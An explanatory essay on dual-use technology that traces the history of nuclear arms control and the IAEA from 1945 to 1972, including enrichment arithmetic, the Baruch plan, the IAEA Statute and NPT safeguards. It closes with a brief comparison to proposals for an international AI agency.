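# Dual-Use Nuclear and AI Technology: The IAEA and the Search for an AI Counterpart

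## What dual use means, with uranium enrichment as the example

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and military ends. Nuclear energy is the standard example, because the materials, machines and knowledge used to run a power station can also help make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful uses and sends inspectors to check that they stay peaceful. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now call it dual-use as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. One idea under discussion is an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

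The United States ran the first reactor, enriched uranium and separated plutonium as part of its wartime bomb project, and used the same techniques for civil purposes only after the war. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* therefore describes nuclear technology as a military technology that also has peaceful uses, and rejects the more comfortable description of it as a civilian enterprise with an unfortunate military side.

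### The senses of the term, and the dilemma

"Dual use" usually means civil and military in arms control, but beneficial and harmful in research ethics. These distinctions overlap but are not the same. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, imagine a drug supplier who releases a pathogen so that the sick will buy the drug, which is harmful but not military. They contrast this with an army that studies how a germ might spread through the air in order to protect people from an enemy's attack. That purpose is military and may well be good, though some of the results could help someone build a biological weapon.

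If "dual use" meant only having both beneficial and harmful uses, it would cover almost everything. *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of the machete, a farm tool that killers used in Rwanda's 1994 genocide. Miller considers it too narrow to limit the term to weapons of mass destruction, because research that makes a dangerous pathogen more transmissible could end in disaster without anyone building a weapon. His working definition covers research or technology with both beneficial and harmful uses, where the harm either involves weapons (usually weapons of mass destruction) or is large in scale without them. He grants that any such definition is partly a stipulation. The choice of definition matters little for nuclear energy, since its main civil use is electricity and its military use is the bomb. It matters more for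 AI, because a police force can do harm with software that no military uses.

Export officials use the term more narrowly still, for a component that has both nuclear and non-nuclear applications. Acton's example is a type of pressure sensor used in enrichment plants and in other industrial processes. In biology, the term's meaning has changed. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern shifted from technologies, which governments tried to contain with export controls, to research itself, and cites an influential 2004 American policy report as an example.

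The dual-use dilemma is the choice of whether to allow a technology and accept some misuse or restrict it and lose some of its benefits. Miller and Selgelid's leading case comes from Australia, where scientists trying to make an infectious contraceptive against plagues of mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox so virulent that it killed vaccinated animals. The research could have benefited the public, but someone might do the same to smallpox. The scientists intended no harm, but they faced the dilemma because of what Miller and Selgelid call secondary users, people who use a result for a purpose its makers never had. Governments face it too, because they are responsible for both the health and the security of their citizens.

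Some physicists faced the same difficulty in the 1940s. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes participants in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, who saw good reasons to seek the knowledge, including the hope that it would deter war, but feared its misuse enough to doubt whether they should take part. Miller argues that ignorance of nuclear science is a loss if the knowledge brings cheap electricity to people with no obvious alternative, but begins to look like a good if the knowledge leads to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He concludes that societies should restrict some dangerous knowledge where they can, which leaves open what to restrict and how far.

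Acton identifies three basic strategies that advanced nuclear states use for dual-use technology: develop it and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions such as inspection, or forgo it and urge others to do the same. A government may use different strategies for different technologies, and the strategies overlap in practice.

### Uranium, plutonium and what the two uses share

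Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in mass: about 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. A reactor keeps that reaction steady and draws heat from it. Most reactors need fuel with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and enrichment is the process of raising that share. The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist Holdren (May 2026), explains that the centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. The gas near the axis becomes very slightly enriched and passes to the next centrifuge, in a series that can include thousands of machines.

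Reactors also produce a second fissile material, plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some of the plutonium remains in the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically for use in reactors or weapons. Acton ranks enrichment and reprocessing as the most sensitive nuclear technologies because both can produce weapon-grade material. Enrichment is much harder to give up than reprocessing, since most power reactors depend on it, while most states have chosen not to reprocess.

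Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to separate, partly because they share material. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium both have civil uses, mainly as reactor fuel, and both can fuel a weapon. The two uses also share equipment. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, every enrichment plant now operating uses centrifuges. Although the association notes that weapons-grade uranium would need a specially designed plant, the basic machine and the gas inside it are the same.

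Knowledge is even harder to control. Acton notes that computer codes written to model a reactor core may be adaptable for weapons studies. Skilled people can also move from civilian to military work. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company, before building up Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

Intention also matters, and no instrument can measure it. Holdren suggests that Iran may have built enrichment plants to have a weapons option, to hedge against Russia stopping fuel supplies for its one power reactor, or to take a first step towards fuelling future reactors at home. He thinks a mixture of all three is most likely. The same centrifuges could serve all three purposes, and they would remain in place if the government changed its mind or lost office. The US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful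 nuclear programmes would be closest to a bomb.

### Most of the work comes early

A short calculation shows how close the two uses lie. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which express how much sorting of isotopes a plant has done, whatever machine does it. The measure rests on a value function,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope, so a plant that splits one stream into a richer and a poorer one increases the total value. The work is that increase: the value of the product plus the value of the depleted remainder (the "tails"), minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass.

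An enrichment plant can make one kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent uranium-235, the usual benchmark for weapons grade, from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, leaving tails at 0.3 per cent. Since no uranium-235 disappears in the plant, the feed must weigh (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms, and 217 kilograms leave as tails. The function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed term gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 units of work.

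Now suppose the plant stops on the way at 4 per cent, an ordinary reactor grade. One kilogram at that level takes about 5.3 units. Reaching a single kilogram at 90 per cent takes 27 kilograms of it, and those embody 143 units, about three quarters of the total. The remaining 50 units divide the 27 kilograms into one kilogram at 90 per cent and 26 kilograms that have dropped back to the natural level, which the plant can use again as feed. The same reckoning at higher grades gives these figures:

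| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done (units) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 24 | 27 | 143 | 74% |
| 20% | 4 | 4.6 | 177 | 92% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 189 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 193 | 100% |

Enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and by 4 per cent enrichment the plant has removed 116 of them, so it has much less material left to handle. The World Nuclear Association calculates that a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel but only 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. It says international agreements supervise enrichment plants so tightly because enriching uranium beyond reactor grade takes little extra effort.

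Published percentages differ a little, mostly because analysts treat the leftovers differently. If the plant strips the later stage's leftovers down to 0.3 per cent as well, instead of recycling them at the natural level, the share of the work already done at 4 per cent enrichment falls to about two thirds. Holdren uses this method with a target of 93 per cent and finds that 71 per cent of the work is done at 5 per cent enrichment. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* puts the share at 70 per cent for uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent and 90 per cent for 19.75 per cent. The choice of method changes the early figures by several points but barely affects the late ones. Holdren finds that 97 per cent of the work is done at 60 per cent enrichment, the highest level Iran had reached before the American strikes of June 2025.

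These numbers don't show how soon a state could have a weapon, because it would also need enough material and would still have to build the weapon. But no physical threshold separates peaceful enrichment from military enrichment. The IAEA calls uranium "highly enriched" above 20 per cent, and by then 92 per cent of the enrichment work is done. The legal limit comes later still. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, forbids countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it allows them to enrich uranium as long as inspectors can verify that the use is peaceful. A state can therefore do most of the work lawfully and openly. Scale adds to the difficulty, since fuelling one large reactor takes about 140,000 units of work a year, more than 700 times the 193 in the example. Inspectors who waited until uranium neared weapons grade would miss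 most of the process.

Better enrichment technology can make secret plants harder to find, and governments do not always consider this risk. In 2006 General Electric acquired the rights to Silex, a process that separates isotopes with lasers. Its nuclear venture with Hitachi advertised a plant that would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, which Acton observes suggests that a secret one would be harder to find. He did not think it was obvious whether the benefits outweighed the risks, but he criticizes the US government for never trying to weigh them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed a plant in 2012, held that its only duty on proliferation was to protect classified information. It left the rest to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. The company did write an assessment, but it was reportedly seven pages long, and three of those pages were biographies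 of the people who wrote it.

### What outsiders can see, and what inspection costs

Governments have nonetheless managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. In 2023, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties of the technology itself explain much of the difference. In a Princeton lecture, *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*, Glaser (2025) said the same two properties often determine whether states can control a dual-use technology.

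Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a peaceful use from a military one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical features, whether the civil and military versions share a path of development, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Battleships score high because their heavy guns and armour identify them as military. Nuclear technology scores low on all four criteria. The lower the score, the closer an outsider has to look and the more an agreement has to rely on inspection. In 1967, a senior American official said that the United States could often locate a foreign nuclear plant on its own but usually could not determine what went on inside it without inspectors.

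Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Wider integration makes inspections riskier, because inspectors learn more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Suppose two countries agreed to ban armed drones and opened their civilian drone factories to each other's inspectors. The inspectors would see whether anyone was fitting weapons. They would also see power systems that a competitor might copy, and learn which factories could supply the army in a war and would therefore be worth attacking.

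Arms control is most likely to succeed when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. Long-range missiles came to meet both conditions. In 1964 the United States wanted extensive on-site inspection for a proposed missile freeze, because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known bases. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Warships had many uses but were easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

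Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for the opposite corner, where a technology is present everywhere and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and the Americans feared that inspections close enough to determine a spacecraft's purpose would expose their most sensitive space systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

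Vaynman and Volpe's evidence covers 24 technologies over 29 periods, but only two of those periods fall in the easiest group. Of the five in the dead zone, one still produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has grave verification problems. The missile agreements also have rival explanations, including better spy satellites and rough parity between the superpowers. They reply with a declassified 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished the rockets by their visible differences. Their theory deliberately leaves politics aside, so it addresses how hard an agreement is to verify and explains little about whether governments want one.

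Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology has few uses. Glaser is slightly more optimistic about telling them apart, and argues that features of older nuclear technologies make this possible to some extent. Inspection is necessary either way, and states can tolerate it because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of industry and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concerns about their country's other defences. They also thought inspections could assure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

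## 1945 to 1957: from international ownership to an agency with inspectors

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members. The commission was to propose ways to exchange basic science for peaceful ends, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and use "inspection and other means" to protect states that kept the rules. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, read this mandate to the commission that June, in the speech that appears as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He also quoted the American, British and Canadian leaders whose declaration of November 1945 had led to the commission. They had warned that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

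### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Only the United States had the bomb, and American officials assumed that the commission would look to them for a plan. The Secretary of State gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which turned to a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. The other four members were three company executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks the panel delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants had set out to find a workable system of inspection, but they came to reject inspection as the main safeguard.

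Their argument starts from the claim that civil and military work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations promised not to make bombs but kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, each would have only the others' word to rely on. The bomb was most dangerous as a surprise weapon, so fear that another government would break its promise would give even an honest one a motive to start a secret programme.

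The consultants doubted that inspectors could remove that fear. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, along every route material could take. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. An inspectorate that did no research would also fall behind, because its staff would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The job would not attract good scientists either, and the consultants compared it to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

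The five gave most weight to rivalry between nations. They expected countries to compete for uranium more fiercely than they already competed for oil, and thought that every inspector who questioned a foreign citizen would be challenging the good faith of that citizen's country. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons offered no prospect of security if it relied only on inspection "and similar police-like methods".

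The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed instead to take dangerous activities out of nations' hands. Making a bomb posed three main problems: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning either into a weapon. The report counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of these problems or could do so after small alterations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, a metal that can yield fissile material in a reactor started with uranium. The Authority would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives.

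International ownership would have made inspection much simpler. An inspector who finds a nationally owned uranium mine has to work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever its purpose, and the consultants called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light". The plan would have created a legal way to distinguish civilian from military activity, which the technology itself does not provide. It looked practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to occur only in special geological conditions.

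Nations and companies could carry on the safe activities under licence. These included using radioactive tracers in medicine and research, running small research reactors and, later, running power reactors on specially treated fuel. The Authority's own plants would have to make that fuel and would generate power in the process, so the consultants expected the Authority to end up with about half of all atomic power. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced.

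The Authority was to promote atomic energy as well as police it, and the consultants thought each job would help the other. Its engineers could choose plant designs that were easy to audit. When they visited a licensed reactor to advise the operators, they would learn more than a policeman would. Development work would also attract able people and keep them at the front of the field.

Barnard and colleagues admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. The plan therefore offered early warning of a bomb programme but left other states to decide how to respond. For suspected secret sites, the consultants suggested that the Authority might present its evidence to a body such as the International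 Court and ask it to request access. They conceded that this raised "a host of questions".

### Denaturing

Power reactors could count as safe only because of denaturing, which is mixing a fissile material with another isotope of the same element. This spoils the material for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot undo the mixture, because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

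The idea of denaturing caught the public's attention, and some people took it for a complete solution. In April 1946 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, brought together twelve of its scientists to correct this view. In a statement that the State Department released in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it might need only months. For some materials, denaturing would only make a weapon less effective. The signatories, who included Oppenheimer, still expected denaturing to help within a wider system of control, but said that it could not provide safety alone.

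Denaturing is a weak barrier for uranium. The usual method is to dilute uranium-235 with uranium-238, which enrichment can remove. Bringing the diluted uranium from reactor grade back to weapons grade takes less than half the work of starting from natural uranium. In 1946 even that work required a large and conspicuous plant. The consultants thought that enrichment plants would probably always be huge and power-hungry, but noted that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later made smaller plants that used much less power possible.

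### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and most of its functions, but asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, where the consultants had wanted ownership in nearly every case. His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work. No country would be able to veto these penalties, even though the UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block such action. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

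The consultants had left negotiators to decide when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that the earlier plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch's audience noticed the difference. Time's *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the hall, but also delegates complaining in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Their complaint was reasonable, because any punishment strong enough to stop a great power would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rules. The clause still mattered greatly to the Soviet Union, because most of the commission sided with the United States and the veto was the Soviets' only protection against being outvoted.

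Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty of his own. According to a secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), the treaty's signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, forbid anyone to make or keep them, and destroy all existing stocks within three months. A committee would then study policing and sanctions. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper account in Papers Past, adds that Gromyko wanted each nation to punish violators within its own borders. It also reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and explosive bullets.

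| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority, as owner | An international authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
| When American bombs go | At a stage left to negotiation | After controls and punishments are in force | Within three months |
| What follows a violation | A clear warning, after which other nations decide | Fixed penalties that no state can veto | National punishment, with the Security Council veto intact |

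Each side's timetable would have left the other exposed. The Authority's first job under the American timetable would have been to survey and control raw materials, so foreign geologists would have been travelling through the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet timetable would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had built a system to detect new ones.

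The Soviet position shifted that autumn, as the historian David Holloway shows from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not get past the Security Council, and the debate that continued into 1948 was a formality.

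### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that the two governments' security needs were incompatible. The US Energy Department stresses in a history on its OSTI website that the United States was rapidly demobilizing its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe. The US government would not give up the bomb without adequate controls, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto.

Holloway's evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The date of the crash programme is better evidence than Gromyko's late recollection, because he was a participant with a reputation to protect. On this reading,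 the Soviet Union made its own proposals mainly to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

American sincerity is also in doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period for lessons about later technologies such as AI. They found that by mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Supporters had backed international control for different reasons, some of them cynical, and officials often improvised with short-term aims and poor information. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Relations between the two powers had been worsening since early 1945, and their interests conflicted around the world.

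If they are right, Baruch's veto clause was not decisive, and the milder Acheson-Lilienthal version would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The Stalin papers fill part of that gap and support the pessimistic reading. The episode is weaker evidence about whether international ownership could have worked, because nobody tried it.

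### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and both it and the United States had moved on to hydrogen weapons. Disarmament talks had made little progress. An Eisenhower Library chronology, put online by the human rights organisation ICAAD, records a Soviet offer in January 1952 to let a ban and international control take effect together. The offer limited how far the control body could interfere, and nothing came of it.

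Eisenhower (1953) took a different approach in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the General Assembly on 8 December. He said that several nations already knew how to make atomic weapons and that others, "possibly all others", eventually would. He proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard this "bank" against seizure and distribute the material for agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity in places that lacked it. The first contributions would be small, which Eisenhower saw as a great virtue because governments could begin without the suspicion that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

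The bank was also meant as a step towards disarmament. Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, explains in *Looking back* (1987) that the chief aim was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. A freeze on new production would follow in time. Without the freeze, small contributions to the bank would not have reduced the American stockpile, which Eisenhower told the Assembly was growing daily.

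Eisenhower's proposal reversed the 1946 plans for civil technology. The consultants had wanted to keep enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors out of national hands before atomic power spread. Eisenhower offered to spread the peaceful uses first, let countries own their reactors, and rely on a promise of peaceful use and some form of checking. The consequences began to become clear in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device.

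### Bargaining over the Statute

The Soviet government was sceptical at first but entered negotiations in 1954. It saw a chance for scientific contacts and political influence, and did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy worldwide. It pressed for close ties between the new agency and the United Nations. Twelve countries drafted the Statute in Washington between February and April 1956, and a larger conference adopted it unanimously that October. In his *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute* (1956), Eisenhower returned to his original idea of contributions from materials that governments had stockpiled for war.

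Safeguards caused the most disagreement. They would apply to countries that asked for help, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could run their weapons programmes without inspection. India and other developing countries objected, and the Soviet Union supported them. The final wording on plutonium looks like a compromise. To prevent stockpiling, the agency may require a country to deposit any surplus with it, but the country may keep what it needs for research and for reactors that it has or is building. It can reclaim the deposit later for those uses.

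The IAEA's Statute (1956) came into force on 29 July 1957. Under Article II, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further "any military purpose", which includes powering a warship as well as making bombs. This duty extends only to assistance that the agency provides, requests, supervises or controls, so it did not cover a reactor that a country built with its own uranium and engineers.

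Article III of the Statute allows the agency to support research, train scientists and set safety standards. The agency may also apply safeguards to a deal between countries if they request it, or to any of a country's nuclear activities if that country requests it. This clause mattered little in 1957, but it later allowed the system to grow without a new agency. The same article forbids the agency to attach political conditions to its assistance that conflict with the Statute, and requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states.

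Article XI sets out the central exchange of help for safeguards. A country that wants help with a nuclear project applies to the agency, which may send experts to examine the plan. The Board of Governors considers whether the project is sound and safe, whether the country could get what it needs elsewhere, and whether resources are shared fairly. If the Board approves, the country promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards.

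Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out those safeguards. The agency can examine a plant's design, demand operating records and approve the method of reprocessing. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose work involves the items under safeguards, as needed to account for the material and check compliance. The agency must consult the country before appointing inspectors, and its officials may accompany them as long as this causes no delay. These broad rights apply only within a project or arrangement that the country has accepted, so they gave inspectors no general right to search for secret plants.

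Inspectors report any violation to the Director General, the head of the staff, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the country to correct the violation and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority.

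The Board holds most of the power. Some of its seats go to the members with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference fills the rest by regional election, though amendments have changed the numbers since 1957. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. A great power therefore cannot block a finding of non-compliance on its own, but it can still veto punishment in the Security Council. Baruch and Gromyko had disagreed over whether to keep that veto, and the Soviet position prevailed.

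### Powers the agency hardly used

Article IX of the Statute set out legal terms for the bank of fissile material that Eisenhower had proposed. Members may hand over as much fissile material as they think advisable, and the agency must protect it from weather, theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. The agency must also avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region, a rule similar to the strategic balance that the consultants had wanted in 1946. The Statute counts guards among the agency's staff. By 1987 Fischer was describing these clauses as "long-forgotten".

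The bank had lost its purpose before the agency opened. By 1957 it was clear that the scheme would not reverse the arms race. Eisenhower had expected fissile material to be scarce and competitive nuclear power to arrive soon, but there was a glut of material and cheap nuclear electricity was still years away. Fischer doubts that the agency would have found many customers for its stores. The agency also lost its expected role as the world's clearing house for nuclear information, because most of the secrets had already been disclosed at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva.

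In 1957 the IAEA had no safeguards system and, in Fischer's words, "nothing to safeguard". Countries bought nuclear supplies either directly from the United States, which applied its own safeguards, or with no safeguards at all. The Board spent much of 1958 arguing about which government should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. The agency found useful work in technical assistance and in promoting radioactive isotopes for medicine and farming. Its first voluntary contribution came from an American schoolboy who had organised a collection in his classroom.

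### One body to promote and to police

The IAEA kept the dual mandate the consultants had recommended, but their best arguments for it depended on international ownership. They expected the Authority to understand the technology because it would run the most advanced plants, and to design those plants so that diversion was easy to detect. The IAEA owned no mines, enrichment plants or power reactors. It inspected plants that governments owned, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

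The IAEA better fits the argument that assistance gives countries a reason to join and accept inspectors. Under Article XI, they cannot receive the assistance without accepting inspection. Developing countries suspicious of safeguards would have had little reason to join an agency that offered only inspection. The incentive is weaker when a country can get the same help elsewhere without conditions, as some could in the late 1950s.

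Critics see a conflict of interest. SourceWatch's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a wiki page hostile to the agency, quotes an unnamed European engineer who studied the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. He said the IAEA "is in the business of promoting nuclear energy, not discouraging it", and accused it of playing down the damage. His complaint concerns accidents and does not show that inspectors overlooked diversion. Fischer thought the agency had performed well after Chernobyl and gained authority as a result.

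Even if no one is biased, promoting nuclear energy also makes inspection harder. Each reactor or laboratory the agency helps to build adds to the material it may have to watch and gives people skills that could serve a weapons programme. If promotion succeeded, the agency would need a larger and better inspectorate every year, and in 1957 it had not yet written the rules for its first inspection.

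## 1957 to 1972: how safeguards came to measure material

The IAEA issued its first inspection rules in 1961 as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26). They applied to small reactors, and the agency extended them to large ones in 1964. Inspectors relied on bookkeeping from the start. *Development of Nuclear Materials Accounting for International Safeguards*, a Los Alamos history by Martin, Augustson and colleagues, traces the practice to these rules and to Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, whose safeguards directorate began work in 1959.

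A broader system, INFCIRC/66, followed in 1965. The agency added rules for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for plants that convert uranium or make fuel in 1968. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text. The rules applied to a state only after it signed an agreement that incorporated them, whether for an IAEA project, a reactor bought abroad or plants it volunteered.

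Safeguards then followed the material. Plutonium came under safeguards if it was produced in an inspected reactor, or from inspected uranium in an uninspected one. A state could remove a batch from safeguards by substituting an equivalent amount of other material.

Inspectors could visit more often where a plant held more sensitive material. To compare materials, the agency used a unit called the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne at 4 per cent counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810. Reactors with no more than one effective kilogram had no routine inspections. Those with between 55 and 60 could have twelve a year, and above 60 the inspectors had access at all times. A large power reactor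 with 80 tonnes of fuel at 3 per cent would hold 72 effective kilograms, enough for access at all times.

INFCIRC/66 covered only what a state had agreed to submit. A country could run an inspected reactor on imported fuel and, a few kilometres away, an uninspected one it had built itself. But the state had to promise not to use the inspected items to further any military purpose, which was a broader prohibition than in the agreements that followed, though those covered far more material.

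### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

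The five members with nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone or help other countries make them, and the other members promise not to make or receive them. Under Article III, the states without weapons also accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, an obligation that falls mainly on the five with weapons.

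Inspectors can check only one side of this bargain. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, no stages and no inspectorate. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice held that it requires governments to conclude disarmament talks as well as hold them, but the weapon states have not acted on that opinion. Article IV doesn't name the technologies it covers, and many governments read it as protecting even enrichment and reprocessing.

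Non-weapon states had a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if they doubted that the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm. Each gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs, which depended on inspection of all the neighbours' nuclear material. The IAEA's Board approved a new model agreement in 1971, and the agency published the corrected text as INFCIRC/153 in June 1972. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement on this model accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The agency keeps a single inventory for the whole country, wherever the material came from.

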